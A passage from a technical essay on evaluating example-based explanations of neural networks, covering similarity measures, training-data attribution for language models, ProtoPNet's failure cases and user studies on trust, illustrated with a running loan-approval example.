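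A high correlation does not prove that a measure ignores the model. A layer with random parameters tends to keep nearby inputs near each other. If the trained layers do too, the two rankings will agree even though the measure used each network's activations. This could well happen with MNIST, where raw pixels already separate the digits fairly well.

### Matching the class and the subclass

The *identical class test* requires the top-ranked training example to have the label the model predicts for the query. The score is the share of queries that pass.

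The *identical subclass test* is stricter. Hanawa and colleagues randomly divided each dataset's original classes into two groups and trained a model only to tell the groups apart. One group might contain cats, ships and frogs, for example. The top-ranked example must come from the same original class as the query, so a cat should retrieve a cat, even though the model never receives the original labels. The test uses only queries that the model classifies correctly.

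The main scores, averaged over datasets and models, are:

| Measure | Randomization test | Class test | Subclass test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs, Euclidean distance | failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Last hidden layer, Euclidean distance | passed | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Last hidden layer, cosine | passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| All hidden layers, cosine | failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Influence functions | passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
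| RelatIF | passed | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Loss gradients, inner product | passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Loss gradients, cosine | passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

The cosine of the loss gradients has the highest score on both matching tests, and Hanawa and colleagues recommend it. The inner products do badly because examples with long gradients are ranked as most similar whatever the query is. With the small convolutional networks, influence functions found the right class for 9% of queries on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10, no better than picking one of the ten classes at random. Dividing an inner product by the lengths of the two vectors, which gives their cosine, helps a great deal. The Fisher kernel, a relative of influence functions that uses the Fisher information instead of the Hessian, scored 0.226 on the class test, while its cosine version averages 0.96 over the same models.

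The rows of the table do not all cover the same models, however. A logistic regression has no hidden layers, so the hidden-layer scores come from the seven deep networks, while the scores for raw inputs and gradient cosine come from all 13 models. Averaging the detailed results over the seven deep networks gives a fairer comparison:

| Measure | Class test | Subclass test |
|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs, Euclidean distance | 0.59 | 0.61 |
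| Last hidden layer, cosine | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| All hidden layers, cosine | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Loss gradients, cosine | 0.99 | 0.72 |

On the subclass test, the activations of all layers now do slightly better than the gradients overall. They do better on the three image networks and on Segment, while the gradients do better on both text datasets and on Vehicle. The evidence for gradient cosine therefore comes more from the class and randomization tests than from the subclass test.

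The last hidden layer, the usual choice for latent distance, is barely better than raw inputs at finding subclasses. A network trained only to separate two groups does not need to keep cats and ships apart in its last layer if both belong to the same group. This result might therefore not be a flaw in the measure. If the network has merged cats with ships by that layer, a search there that returns a ship for a cat describes the network correctly.

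Hanawa and colleagues considered that a model might ignore the subclasses, in which case no faithful explanation could pass the test. They drew two-dimensional maps of the activations from all layers and found fairly clear clusters for the subclasses of MNIST and TREC, but vague ones for CIFAR-10 and AGNews. The maps suggest that the networks represent subclasses somewhere, but not that their predictions depend on them. The random grouping of the subclasses is a better reason to think they do. Cats, ships and frogs share no obvious feature that the other group lacks, so the network probably has to learn to recognise each of them.

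### How the class test favours labels

Loss gradients depend on the example's label, which gives them an advantage on a test that checks labels. On CIFAR-10, the logistic regression classified only 35% of test images correctly, yet gradient cosine found a training image with the predicted label for nearly every query. Raw distance did so for 24% of queries. Gradient cosine's near-perfect score doesn't depend on the model having learned much about the images.

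The test also ignores the model's prediction for the example. A search by the inner product of loss gradients therefore passes when it returns file D for q, even though the network would deny D.

A good measure can also fail the class test. Suppose the loan network gives one applicant a score of 3.01 and another a score of 2.99, and their hidden activations are almost identical. A good measure would rate the two as similar, but they fall on opposite sides of the threshold, so each would fail the class test as an example for the other. Hanawa and colleagues present both matching tests as tests of plausibility. They require the same class because users may stop trusting a model whose explanations look illogical. Of the three tests, only the randomization test is meant to check faithfulness.

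Users often see several examples, so Hanawa and colleagues also ran stricter tests in which all ten top-ranked examples had to match. With the small CIFAR-10 network, gradient cosine passed the stricter class test for 92% of queries and last-layer cosine for 33%. With MobileNetV2, last-layer cosine passed for 98% and gradient cosine for 92%. The ten-example subclass test was almost impossible to pass on photographs. Gradient cosine passed it for 1% of queries with the small network and 6% with MobileNetV2.

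### Passing without explaining anything

A sham measure can pass all three tests. One such measure takes the training examples whose label matches the model's prediction and ranks the one with the smallest raw distance to the query first. It then ranks all the other examples in random order, using the network's parameters to seed the random-number generator.

- *Randomization test.* Different parameters produce a different random order, so the correlation is close to 0.
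- *Class test.* The top example always has the predicted label, so the score is 1.000.
- *Subclass test.* Whenever raw distance finds the right subclass, so does the sham, because an example from the right subclass also has the right label. The score is at least 0.644, which is above that of the last hidden layer.

The sham's top example depends on the model only through the predicted class, so for q the sham would return the same file for the loan network and the simple income rule. The sham passes the randomization test because that test compares complete rankings, while the user sees only the top example. Comparing just the first few examples would be stricter, but it would still show only that the examples change with the model, not that they change for the right reason.

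### Removing examples and retraining

Deletion tests check a claim about cause and effect. If a method says that certain training examples pulled the model away from its prediction for the query, then training without them should strengthen that prediction. Tsai and colleagues tested this as follows:

1. Rank the training examples by their estimated effect on the query's score, with the most negative first.
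2. Remove the top of the list, up to 10% of the training set in steps of 2%.
3. Retrain the network after each removal and record how much the query's score rises.
4. Average the changes.

Retraining takes a lot of computation, so they reduced each dataset to two classes with about 6,000 training examples each and used three-layer convolutional networks. They averaged results over 50 networks for images and 200 for text, with ten queries per network.

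To compare kernels, they gave every kernel the same example weights. The weight of a training example was the sum of its prediction errors over the training steps that used it, with each error multiplied by the step size. Higher scores are better:

| Kernel | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Toxicity (comments) | AGNews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer activations | 3.44 | 2.26 | 1.34 | 2.14 |
| Output gradients, untrained network | 3.18 | 1.35 | 0.63 | 1.81 |
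| Output gradients, halfway through training | 3.63 | 2.67 | 1.90 | 2.54 |
| Output gradients, trained network | 3.52 | 3.26 | 2.08 | 2.56 |
| Influence functions | 3.66 | 3.46 | 0.42 | 0.92 |
| Random removal | −0.50 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

The trained network's gradients clearly beat or appear to beat last-layer activations on three of the datasets, with the largest difference on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the 95% confidence intervals extend nearly 0.5 to each side, so the test does not distinguish the kernels, and even the untrained network does about as well as the others. Influence functions scored low on text, but Tsai and colleagues computed them using only the last layer's parameters, because the text networks' 1.6 million parameters were too many for the Hessian. They recommend the trained network's output gradients because this kernel did well on all four datasets.

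But a deletion score measures influence, and similarity is only one part of that. In another experiment, they kept the kernel of the trained network fixed and changed only the example weights. On MNIST, weights from the final prediction errors gave a score of 2.41, while weights from errors added up over training gave 3.52. The score rose by nearly half even though the similarities between examples did not change. They suggest that the errors at the end of training are too small to be informative.

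The test also uses the wrong examples for a factual explanation, because it removes those that worked against the prediction, whereas the applicant behind q wants to see the approved files that resemble the application. Distances do not identify harmful examples unless one adds a signed weight. Duplicates are also a problem, as they are in leave-one-out retraining. A loan officer's claim that a file is similar needs a different test from a claim that the file caused the approval.

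### Predicting the effect of training data on language models

Retraining a large language model even once is usually too expensive, so researchers test on small models or look for substitutes. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. Their main test, the *linear datamodeling score*, has four steps:

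1. Draw 100 random subsets of the fine-tuning data and train a copy of the model on each.
2. Record the loss of every copy on a test example.
3. Use the method under test to predict the same results, for instance by adding up the scores of the training examples in each subset.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual results, and average it over the test examples.

The table shows the correlations multiplied by 100. FLAN is a collection of 66 language tasks, Alpaca and Tulu contain instructions with responses, and SafeRLHF contains safe and unsafe responses.

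| Method | FLAN | Alpaca | Tulu | SafeRLHF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer hidden states | 0.74 | 0.87 | 1.89 | 11.94 | 3.86 |
| TF-IDF (weighted word matches) | 2.52 | 7.24 | 5.24 | 24.94 | 9.98 |
| GTE-Small (a text-embedding model) | 0.92 | 1.74 | 1.14 | 26.80 | 7.65 |
| TracIn | 14.75 | 9.21 | 10.75 | 10.60 | 11.33 |
| LoGra (compressed influence functions) | 19.75 | 12.38 | 14.88 | 26.82 | 18.45 |
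| AirRep | 21.11 | 22.58 | 15.14 | 46.08 | 26.23 |

Similarity of hidden states predicts almost nothing on the first three datasets, even though hidden states are the model's own representations. Counting matching words works better. On SafeRLHF, the text-embedding model does as well as LoGra without access to Qwen, presumably because the wording reveals whether a response is safe. Gradient-based measures do better on the other datasets, but even LoGra's average corresponds to a correlation of only 0.18.

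Sun and colleagues also adapted the identical class test by checking whether the top examples come from the same task, source or safety category as the query. On FLAN, the text-embedding model identified the correct task out of 66 for 51% of queries, although its correlation with the retraining results was below 0.01. On Tulu, it scored 76.6%, the same as a smaller version of LoGra whose correlation was about nine times as high. A measure can therefore group examples sensibly but predict their effect on the model very poorly.

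AirRep, which the paper introduces, learns its similarity measure from retraining results. Sun and colleagues trained 10,000 copies of the small Qwen model on different subsets and adjusted a text encoder until its similarities predicted which subsets would help with a given query. AirRep also gives more weight to the few examples in a subset that matter most for the query. Most of the improvement over GTE-Small, from 7.65 to 19.82, comes from training the encoder, and the rest comes from the weighting.

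The same encoder also did about as well as the best gradient methods when applied to Qwen models with up to 7 billion parameters. This is convenient, but it weakens the claim that AirRep explains a particular model. Once trained, the encoder compares texts without using the model being explained, so it gives the same neighbours for all of these models. It has learned which texts tend to influence models of this family, and could not reflect an unusual fault in one of them.

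Other evaluations disagree about how far to trust gradients. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reports that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings it tried. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) retrained GPT-2-type models on controlled splits of the data, using between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. They tested whether the examples that three gradient methods rank as influential have properties relevant to the output. On average they do, both for linguistic phenomena and for factual knowledge. But the examples do not always have the target property itself, and the number of relevant examples and the way they are relevant depend on the setting.

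### Stating a fact and changing a prediction

Larger models can be tested with facts, because one can check whether a training passage states a given fact. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 365 million web passages. They then searched all the passages for examples behind 5,415 factual completions, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country: USA".

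They scored the results by mean reciprocal rank and by *tail-patch* score. The mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1/r, where r is the rank of the first passage that states the fact, so it is 1 if such a passage always comes first. The tail-patch score measures how the retrieved passages affect the model. For each of the top ten passages, they took one more training step on that passage, starting from the trained model, and recorded the change in the probability of the right answer. The score is the average of these changes.

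| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keyword search) | 0.687 | +0.83% |
| Gecko (a text-embedding model) | 0.636 | +0.54% |
| Loss gradients, inner product | 0.003 | +0.04% |
| Loss gradients, cosine | 0.252 | +1.95% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | +2.11% |

TrackStar, the paper's own method, is a gradient cosine with further corrections. It was better than keyword search at finding passages that change the prediction, but much worse at finding passages that state the fact. In a second experiment, on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, a training step on the sentences TrackStar selected raised the probability by 0.90%, compared with 0.52% for sentences known to state the fact, so the difference between the methods is more than a failure by TrackStar to find the right passages.

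This may be because the model predicts from names and general associations when it has not learned the particular fact. For the prediction that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany, the top passage was about the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. For the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, it was about a professor called Alemayehu Mariam. A passage that states the fact would be a more plausible explanation, but the odd passage could be more faithful. Some results are just noise, though, such as a podcast about comics for the fact that Cadillac began in Detroit.

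The tail-patch score inherently favors gradients, much as the class test favors labels, because it measures the effect of one training step, which is what a gradient product estimates. Chang and colleagues chose the score because they could not repeat the training. It measures what the model would learn from a passage now, but the original training may have used the passage much earlier, when the model was quite different.

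Keyword search also has an advantage when the passage and the query share names. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) removed much of this advantage by replacing names in the supporting examples with related but wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft. With the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, BM25 then found 31% of the supporting examples among its top 50 results, while hidden-state similarity found 62.5% and gradient cosine 62.6%. The paper reports that attribution methods consistently beat the simpler baselines here, but for this model the difference between gradients and hidden states is negligible. The difference was substantial with Pythia-1B, a smaller model, where gradients found 49% and hidden states 38%.

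The size of the search set also matters, because a measure that works on a small benchmark may be useless for searching a real training set. When Chang and colleagues tested TRAK, an earlier gradient method, with 300 wrong candidates per fact, its mean reciprocal rank was 0.401, similar to its published result. When they had it search all 19.6 million sentences, the value fell to 0.001.

### Choosing and filtering training data

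Jiao and colleagues also compared the measures on practical tasks, where simple similarity often did best. In one task, they used each method to choose data for fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for a particular test. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the model answered 61.2% of questions correctly with data chosen by hidden-state similarity, 59.5% with BM25 and 58.4% with gradient cosine. Three runs with randomly selected data averaged 60.2% and ranged from 59.4% to 60.9%, so these differences are small. However, gradient cosine did worse than the random average on all three tests and needed the most computation. In another task, they chose pretraining data for a 1-billion-parameter model, and the results for BM25, hidden states and gradient cosine were within 0.03 points of each other after 30,000 steps.

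Another task was to find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations, using other unsafe examples as queries. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every unsafe example ranks above every harmless one and below 0.01 for a random ranking. With Llama 3.1 8B, hidden-state similarity scored 0.989 and gradient cosine scored 0.567.

They then added decoys, in which a user makes a dangerous request and the assistant refuses. Hidden-state similarity fell to 0.585 and gradient cosine to 0.442. The decoys resemble the unsafe examples in style and subject, and the measures did not reliably distinguish refusals from harmful answers. The score for Wildguard, a language model trained to classify unsafe text, fell only from 0.827 to 0.817. Hidden-state similarity had scored almost perfectly before only because, without decoys, matching the subject was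 enough to find the unsafe examples.

A similarity measure can do well at these tasks without explaining the model. The best data for a fine-tuning run may not be the data that shaped an earlier prediction, and a detector can be excellent at finding unsafe text without using the model. The result on decoys is the most relevant to explanations, because decoys separate examples that share a subject from examples that teach the same behaviour.

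### Whether different queries get different examples

A method that shows the same few examples for every query can't explain much about any one prediction. A simple measure of overlap between two explanations is the number of examples they share divided by the number of distinct examples across both. Two lists of five that share two examples have an overlap of 2/8 = 0.25. For a large set of queries, one can count the distinct examples across all the lists.

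In the loan example, the inner product of loss gradients returns D for q. It also returns D for another applicant, with an income of 4 and a debt of 1, where D scores 3.3 and C scores 0.9. Hanawa and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10. Influence functions, the Fisher kernel and the plain inner product repeatedly returned a few images with very long gradients, regardless of the query's class.

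Barshan and colleagues used this count, which shows that RelatIF repeats images far less than influence functions do. But low overlap doesn't prove that the explanations are good. Choosing five of the 50,000 training images at random for each of their 10,000 queries would produce about 31,600 different images, more than either method produces, but these images would explain nothing. Some overlap is also right, since two nearly identical applicants should see the same files. The count is useful mainly for detecting a method that ignores the query.

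Normalising the gradients leaves some causes of overlap. The factual queries of Chang and colleagues all follow templates such as "... is located in the following country", so their gradients have much in common. Passages that match the template rank highly for many queries, whichever place the query names. TrackStar reduces the weight of the roughly 1,000 gradient components, out of 65,000, that are strongest across the set of queries. On the Wikipedia sentences, this raised the mean reciprocal rank from 0.295 to 0.365. The reweighting also makes the examples for one query depend partly on which other queries the researcher included.

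## Whether people see the similarity the model used

Even when a search picks the right examples, they can mislead people. Poché and colleagues imagine someone comparing two objects that are both red and round. The person may think the colour matters when the model used the shape. They can't discover this mistake from the examples, because the objects share both properties.

The loan files have the same problem. Contribution distance puts C closest to q because income exceeds debt by two units in both. But the loan officer sees only the forms, (3, 1, 0) and (5, 3, 0), which differ in income and debt. The only matching entry is x3, which has no effect on the score. An officer who looks for matching entries would tell the applicant that x3 explains the approval.

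### Where ProtoPNet and people disagree

ProtoPNet should be an easy case, because it computes its predictions from its similarity scores. Chen and colleagues found that the image patches closest to a prototype generally show the same thing, such as the heads of black-footed albatrosses. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue that people can interpret such a network only if it gives two patches a high score exactly when they look alike to a person. They tested whether patches with high scores look alike and whether patches that look alike get high scores, using the same 200 bird species as Chen and colleagues.

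To test whether a high score means that two patches look alike, they tried to move a match to an absurd place:

1. Take a correctly classified photograph and a prototype that matches a sensible part of it, such as the bird's head.
2. Choose another part, such as the stomach.
3. Adjust the pixels in small steps to raise the prototype's score at the stomach and lower it at the head. No pixel value may change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.
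4. Check where the prototype now matches best.

People cannot see such small changes, and the network still classified the altered birds correctly. But it now matched the prototype of a head to a stomach, sometimes with a higher score than the real head had received. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated this on 200 photographs, trying to move each of the five best-matching prototypes. They moved at least one in 99.5% of photographs for a network based on ResNet18 and in 93% for one based on the larger ResNet34.

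These rates don't show how often ordinary photographs produce absurd matches, because the changes were designed to cause them. In a more realistic second experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues saved the photographs of 100 of the species as low-quality JPEG files, trained new networks, and compared the scores for compressed and clean versions of the same test photograph. Something similar could happen by accident if a dataset combines several sources. People barely notice the traces that compression leaves, but in the examples Hoffmann and colleagues present, the scores dropped sharply when they removed the compression.

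The ResNet18 version classified 80.2% of test photographs correctly when those of the same 100 species were compressed, and 44.8% when all the photographs were clean. If its accuracy on the other 100 species was also about 80%, it recognised only about one in ten clean photographs of the species it had learned from compressed files. It had evidently learned to use the compression traces. But its explanation consisted of two patches of birds, and a reader would naturally have assumed that the prediction was based on plumage. The explanation was faithful in the sense that the scores determined the prediction, but it misled the reader about what the model had used.

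Both problems can be partly fixed. Training on deliberately altered images lowered the success rate of the first experiment to 34% for ResNet18 and 27% for ResNet34, but it reduced each network's accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Compressing a random half of the training images, regardless of species, made the scores less erratic. The ResNet18 version then classified 74.7% of photographs correctly with compression and 76.3% without it.

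### Changing one property at a time

Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, identify the property behind a match by altering it. They make five versions of each photograph, with changed hue, shape, texture, contrast or saturation. For each version, the importance of the altered property is

importance = g − ĝ,

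where g is the original photograph's similarity score with a prototype and ĝ is the score after the change. If a patch scores 3.0, and shifting its colours lowers this to 2.9 while warping its outline lowers it to 1.2, then hue has an importance of 0.1 and shape has 1.8. To make these numbers comparable, Nauta and colleagues set the strength of each alteration so that all five move the images equally far in latent space on average.

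They also calculate an overall importance for each prototype by averaging over the training images, weighting each image by its original score g. Suppose one image scores 4 and loses 2 points when its hue changes, while another scores 0.5 and loses nothing because the prototype is not really present in it. The plain average is 1, but the weighted average is (4 × 2 + 0.5 × 0) / 4.5 = 1.78.

Some prototypes depended on features a person probably wouldn't guess. One shows a water bird's webbed feet, but hue mattered far more than shape, and the best matches from other species were birds with red feet. Another shows a red eye, but it also matched black-eyed birds because it responds to the dark and light stripes around the eye. Several prototypes of the white pelican look nearly identical, yet one depended mainly on shape and contrast, another on texture, and two on hue.

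Nauta and colleagues did not test whether these scores help people. They argue that users cannot correctly say what matters to the model. Instead they compared the overall scores from the training and test images and reported no significant difference. But their p-values are below about one in a million, which would normally indicate a significant difference. The matches from other species are better evidence, although they cover only a few selected prototypes.

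The same procedure works on the loan network. Here C is altered in four ways, and the table shows how each change affects its contribution distance from q:

| Change to C | Distance from q |
|---|---|
| none | 0.20 |
| x3 from 0 to 4 | 0.20 |
| income from 5 to 4 | 2.01 |
| debt from 3 to 2 | 2.00 |
| income from 5 to 4 and debt from 3 to 2 | 0.10 |

The loan officer can now rule out x3. But changing one input at a time suggests that C matches q on income and on debt separately. Only the last row shows that the match depends on the difference between the two. Nauta and colleagues acknowledge that their scores leave out such interactions.

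The method also tests only the properties that someone thought to alter. The JPEG experiment in effect adds compression as a sixth property, which Hoffmann and colleagues could test because they themselves had added the compression traces.

### How readers use the neighbours

Gates, Leake and Wilkerson note that few studies have tested case-based explanations with users. In the studies that Poché and colleagues cite, users generally found similar examples more convincing than other explanations.

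*Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example* (Kenny, Ford and colleagues, 2021) reports three user studies with a network that classifies handwritten digits. Participants saw right and wrong classifications, with or without neighbours that a twin system had found by comparing contributions. They rated how correct and reasonable each classification was, how much they trusted the system and how satisfied they were with it. The researchers also varied the share of errors between 3% and 60%.

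Showing people the neighbours only made the model's errors seem less incorrect. It did not increase trust, which fell as errors became more common, starting at an error rate of 3%. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) reports the same pattern from two experiments with 349 people, in which trust fell once the error rate rose above 4%.

Keane and colleagues describe this effect as an improvement in how people perceive the errors. If a network classifies a 6 as a 1 and the nearest training example is a 1 that looks like that 6, a person shown that example can see how the mistake came about. But the classification is still wrong, and someone whose job is to catch errors is worse off if those errors look more acceptable.

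These studies used digits that everybody can read. Ford and Keane (2022) studied how expertise affects people's understanding of such examples, with 96 participants. They later wrote that non-experts struggle in unfamiliar domains, particularly when the model is wrong.

Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, tried to help these readers by choosing different examples. They recruited 98 native English speakers and showed them digits in Kannada, an Indian script. After a brief introduction to the script, each participant judged 36 classifications, half of them wrong, with three training images beside each one. One group saw the nearest neighbours by contributions. The other saw images chosen for being typical of the predicted class, in three steps:

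1. Build a prototype of the class by taking the median value of each pixel over its training images.
2. Use two attribution methods to find the regions of the image that matter most for the class.
3. Choose the three training images that differ least from the prototype in those regions.

Participants rated the correctness of each classification on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave wrong classifications 2.49 when shown typical images and 2.83 when shown nearest neighbours. Their ratings of right classifications were almost the same, at 4.33 and 4.35. The group shown typical images also decided faster and judged more accurately whether the network was right, but did not trust the system more.

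Here a lower rating for errors counts as success, whereas Keane and colleagues welcomed a higher one. Both results probably have the same cause. When a network misreads a digit, its nearest neighbours in the predicted class tend to be atypical examples that look like the query, which makes the error seem reasonable. Typical examples of that class look different from the query, so the reader notices that something is wrong.

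But readers learn little from the typical images about why the network made the prediction, because the formula for choosing them compares each candidate with the prototype, not with the query. If the search covers the whole class, every image that the network classifies as the same digit gets the same three examples. These help the reader check the answer by showing what the digit should look like, as a printed table of Kannada digits would. The study had no group without examples, so we cannot tell from it whether the nearest neighbours were better than no examples.

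Trust is a poor measure of whether an explanation works. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which people took the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. When the model was wrong, they performed best in the conditions they trusted least. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of studies on AI-assisted decisions, lists more informative measures, including over-reliance (following the model when it is wrong) and under-reliance (rejecting its advice when it is right).

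### Showing what the examples share

One way to address the gap is to keep the examples that the model's similarity selects and explain what connects them to the query. The second step of SimplEx does this with a score for each input feature. *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* does it for images by marking several parts of the query and linking each to training images. In a user study with ambiguous photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, the highlighting made people's sense of whether a classification was correct more appropriate. The same examples without highlighting did not have this effect.

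Highlighting shows where the match is, but not which property matters there. If it marks all of each red, round object, the reader still has to guess whether the model matched them by colour or by shape. The scores of Nauta and colleagues address this question and could be shown beside the highlighted parts.

More examples can also help. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *This Looks Like Those*, changed ProtoPNet to illustrate each prototype with several image patches instead of one. A reader who sees that all the patches are the same shade of blue can infer that the shade matters. Ma and colleagues report that accuracy stayed about the same.

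In the loan example, suppose the search set also contains an application (8, 6, 7). It has h1 = 2 and h2 = 6, so its contribution distance from q is 0.50 and the network approves it. Comparing it with q and C rules out x3 as the common property, and an attentive loan officer may notice that income exceeds debt by two units in all three. But more examples help only if they differ in the properties that don't matter. If ProtoPNet learned a species from compressed photographs, all the training patches for that species would show both its plumage and the compression traces, so seeing more of them wouldn't help people tell which one the model used.

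### Training the model to agree with people

The other response is to change the model so that the examples it treats as similar also look similar to people. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, collected human judgments by showing people a reference image r and two candidates and asking which candidate looked more like r. If a is the candidate that people chose and b is the other one, the *triplet loss* is

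max(d(r, a) − d(r, b) + 1, 0),

where d is the Euclidean distance in latent space. If a is 2.0 away from r and b is 2.5 away, the loss is 0.5, and training pushes the distances apart until b is at least one unit farther away than a. Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on the sum of this loss and the usual classification loss, with equal weights.

They tested the result on 200 photographs of butterflies and moths, with 4,000 human judgments, and on 3,166 chest X-rays with and without pneumonia, with 2,000 judgments. The participants were online workers without medical training. Each saw a test image with one training example from each class, but not the model's prediction, and had to choose the class. They answered correctly this often:

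| How the examples were chosen | Butterflies and moths | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest in an ordinary classifier | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| At random from each class | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Nearest in the human-aligned classifier | 95.3% | 79.1% |

The ordinary classifiers were over 97% accurate on both tasks, but their nearest neighbours helped people no more than random examples did, and on the butterfly task they helped less. The butterfly test set had only 40 images, so its exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, but the differences are large.

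Much of the improvement probably came from the examples from the other class, since better matches within a class do not seem to be the main source. When Liu and colleagues asked people to compare the nearest examples from the same class, people preferred the human-aligned model's examples only 53% of the time for butterflies and moths and 52% of the time for X-rays. The X-ray result was not significantly different from chance.

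Liu and colleagues also tested whether the triplets help only because they carry extra information about the labels. They used images of fictional insects and a simulated person who compares them by a fixed formula. With triplets derived from the class labels alone, the simulated person's accuracy was 72%, compared with 90% for the ordinary classifier. Triplets based on the simulated person's similarity judgments raised the simulated person's accuracy to about 95%, even when both candidates came from the same class and the triplets therefore contained no information about the labels.

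### Persuasion or justification

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that examples chosen to suit the reader may be plausible without being faithful to the model. If one model makes the prediction and a second model, trained only to imitate human judgments, selects the examples, then in their words "it becomes persuasion rather than justification". They therefore use a single representation for both, so that the examples come from the same latent space as the prediction.

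This helps less than it seems to, because predictions and human judgments can depend on different parts of the representation. Suppose loan officers consider two applications alike when the incomes are close. If we add a third hidden unit to the loan network, h3 = 10 x1, with an output weight of 0, the network computes every score as before, but the latent distances from q become 5.12 for A, 8.04 for B and 20.1 for C. A replaces B as the nearest file, as the officers would expect. Weighting the activations would remove the new unit's effect, since the contribution distances do not change. It would also remove the agreement with the officers.

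The human-aligned network is also a new model, so its neighbours cannot account for decisions that a bank has already made with another one.

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues showed people the nearest example from the predicted class and the farthest example from the other class, which made the predicted class look like the obvious choice. With the human-aligned model, people's accuracy rose to 97.8% on butterflies and moths and 90.0% on X-rays. In a version with the fictional insects, the simulated person compared only tail length and texture, which are unrelated to the class, and still chose the right answer every time. The answers were right because the model's predictions were, and the simulated person had learned nothing about what separates the classes. Liu and colleagues used this arrangement only to evaluate the representations, and they advise against it in practice because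 it encourages over-reliance.

The better response depends on what the reader wants to know. An applicant who asks why the network approved q needs examples chosen by the network's own similarity, with an explanation of what they share. An engineer looking for faults also needs examples chosen this way, because a match that makes no sense to a person may be the most useful result. Examples chosen to look sensible would tend to hide such a match.

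A doctor reading an X-ray is instead asking whether the patient has pneumonia. Earlier X-rays with confirmed diagnoses are evidence about the patient whether or not they reflect how a model works. So it makes sense to choose cases the doctor can compare with the new one, and to judge the method by how often the doctor is right, including when the model is wrong. The study by Liu and colleagues supports this use only in part. Its participants were not doctors, and they were still far less accurate (79.1%) than the ordinary classifier alone (97.3%). But a person often has to make the final decision for legal or ethical reasons, and then the relevant comparison is with what that person would decide without the examples.

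To decide whether to lend, a loan officer can use earlier files that she considers similar, if she knows whether those applicants repaid. To tell an applicant why the network approved the application, she needs C and the fact that income exceeds debt by two units in both C and the applicant's file. If her screen shows the network's decision next to files chosen to match her judgment of similarity, it should label them as similar applications, not as reasons for the decision.
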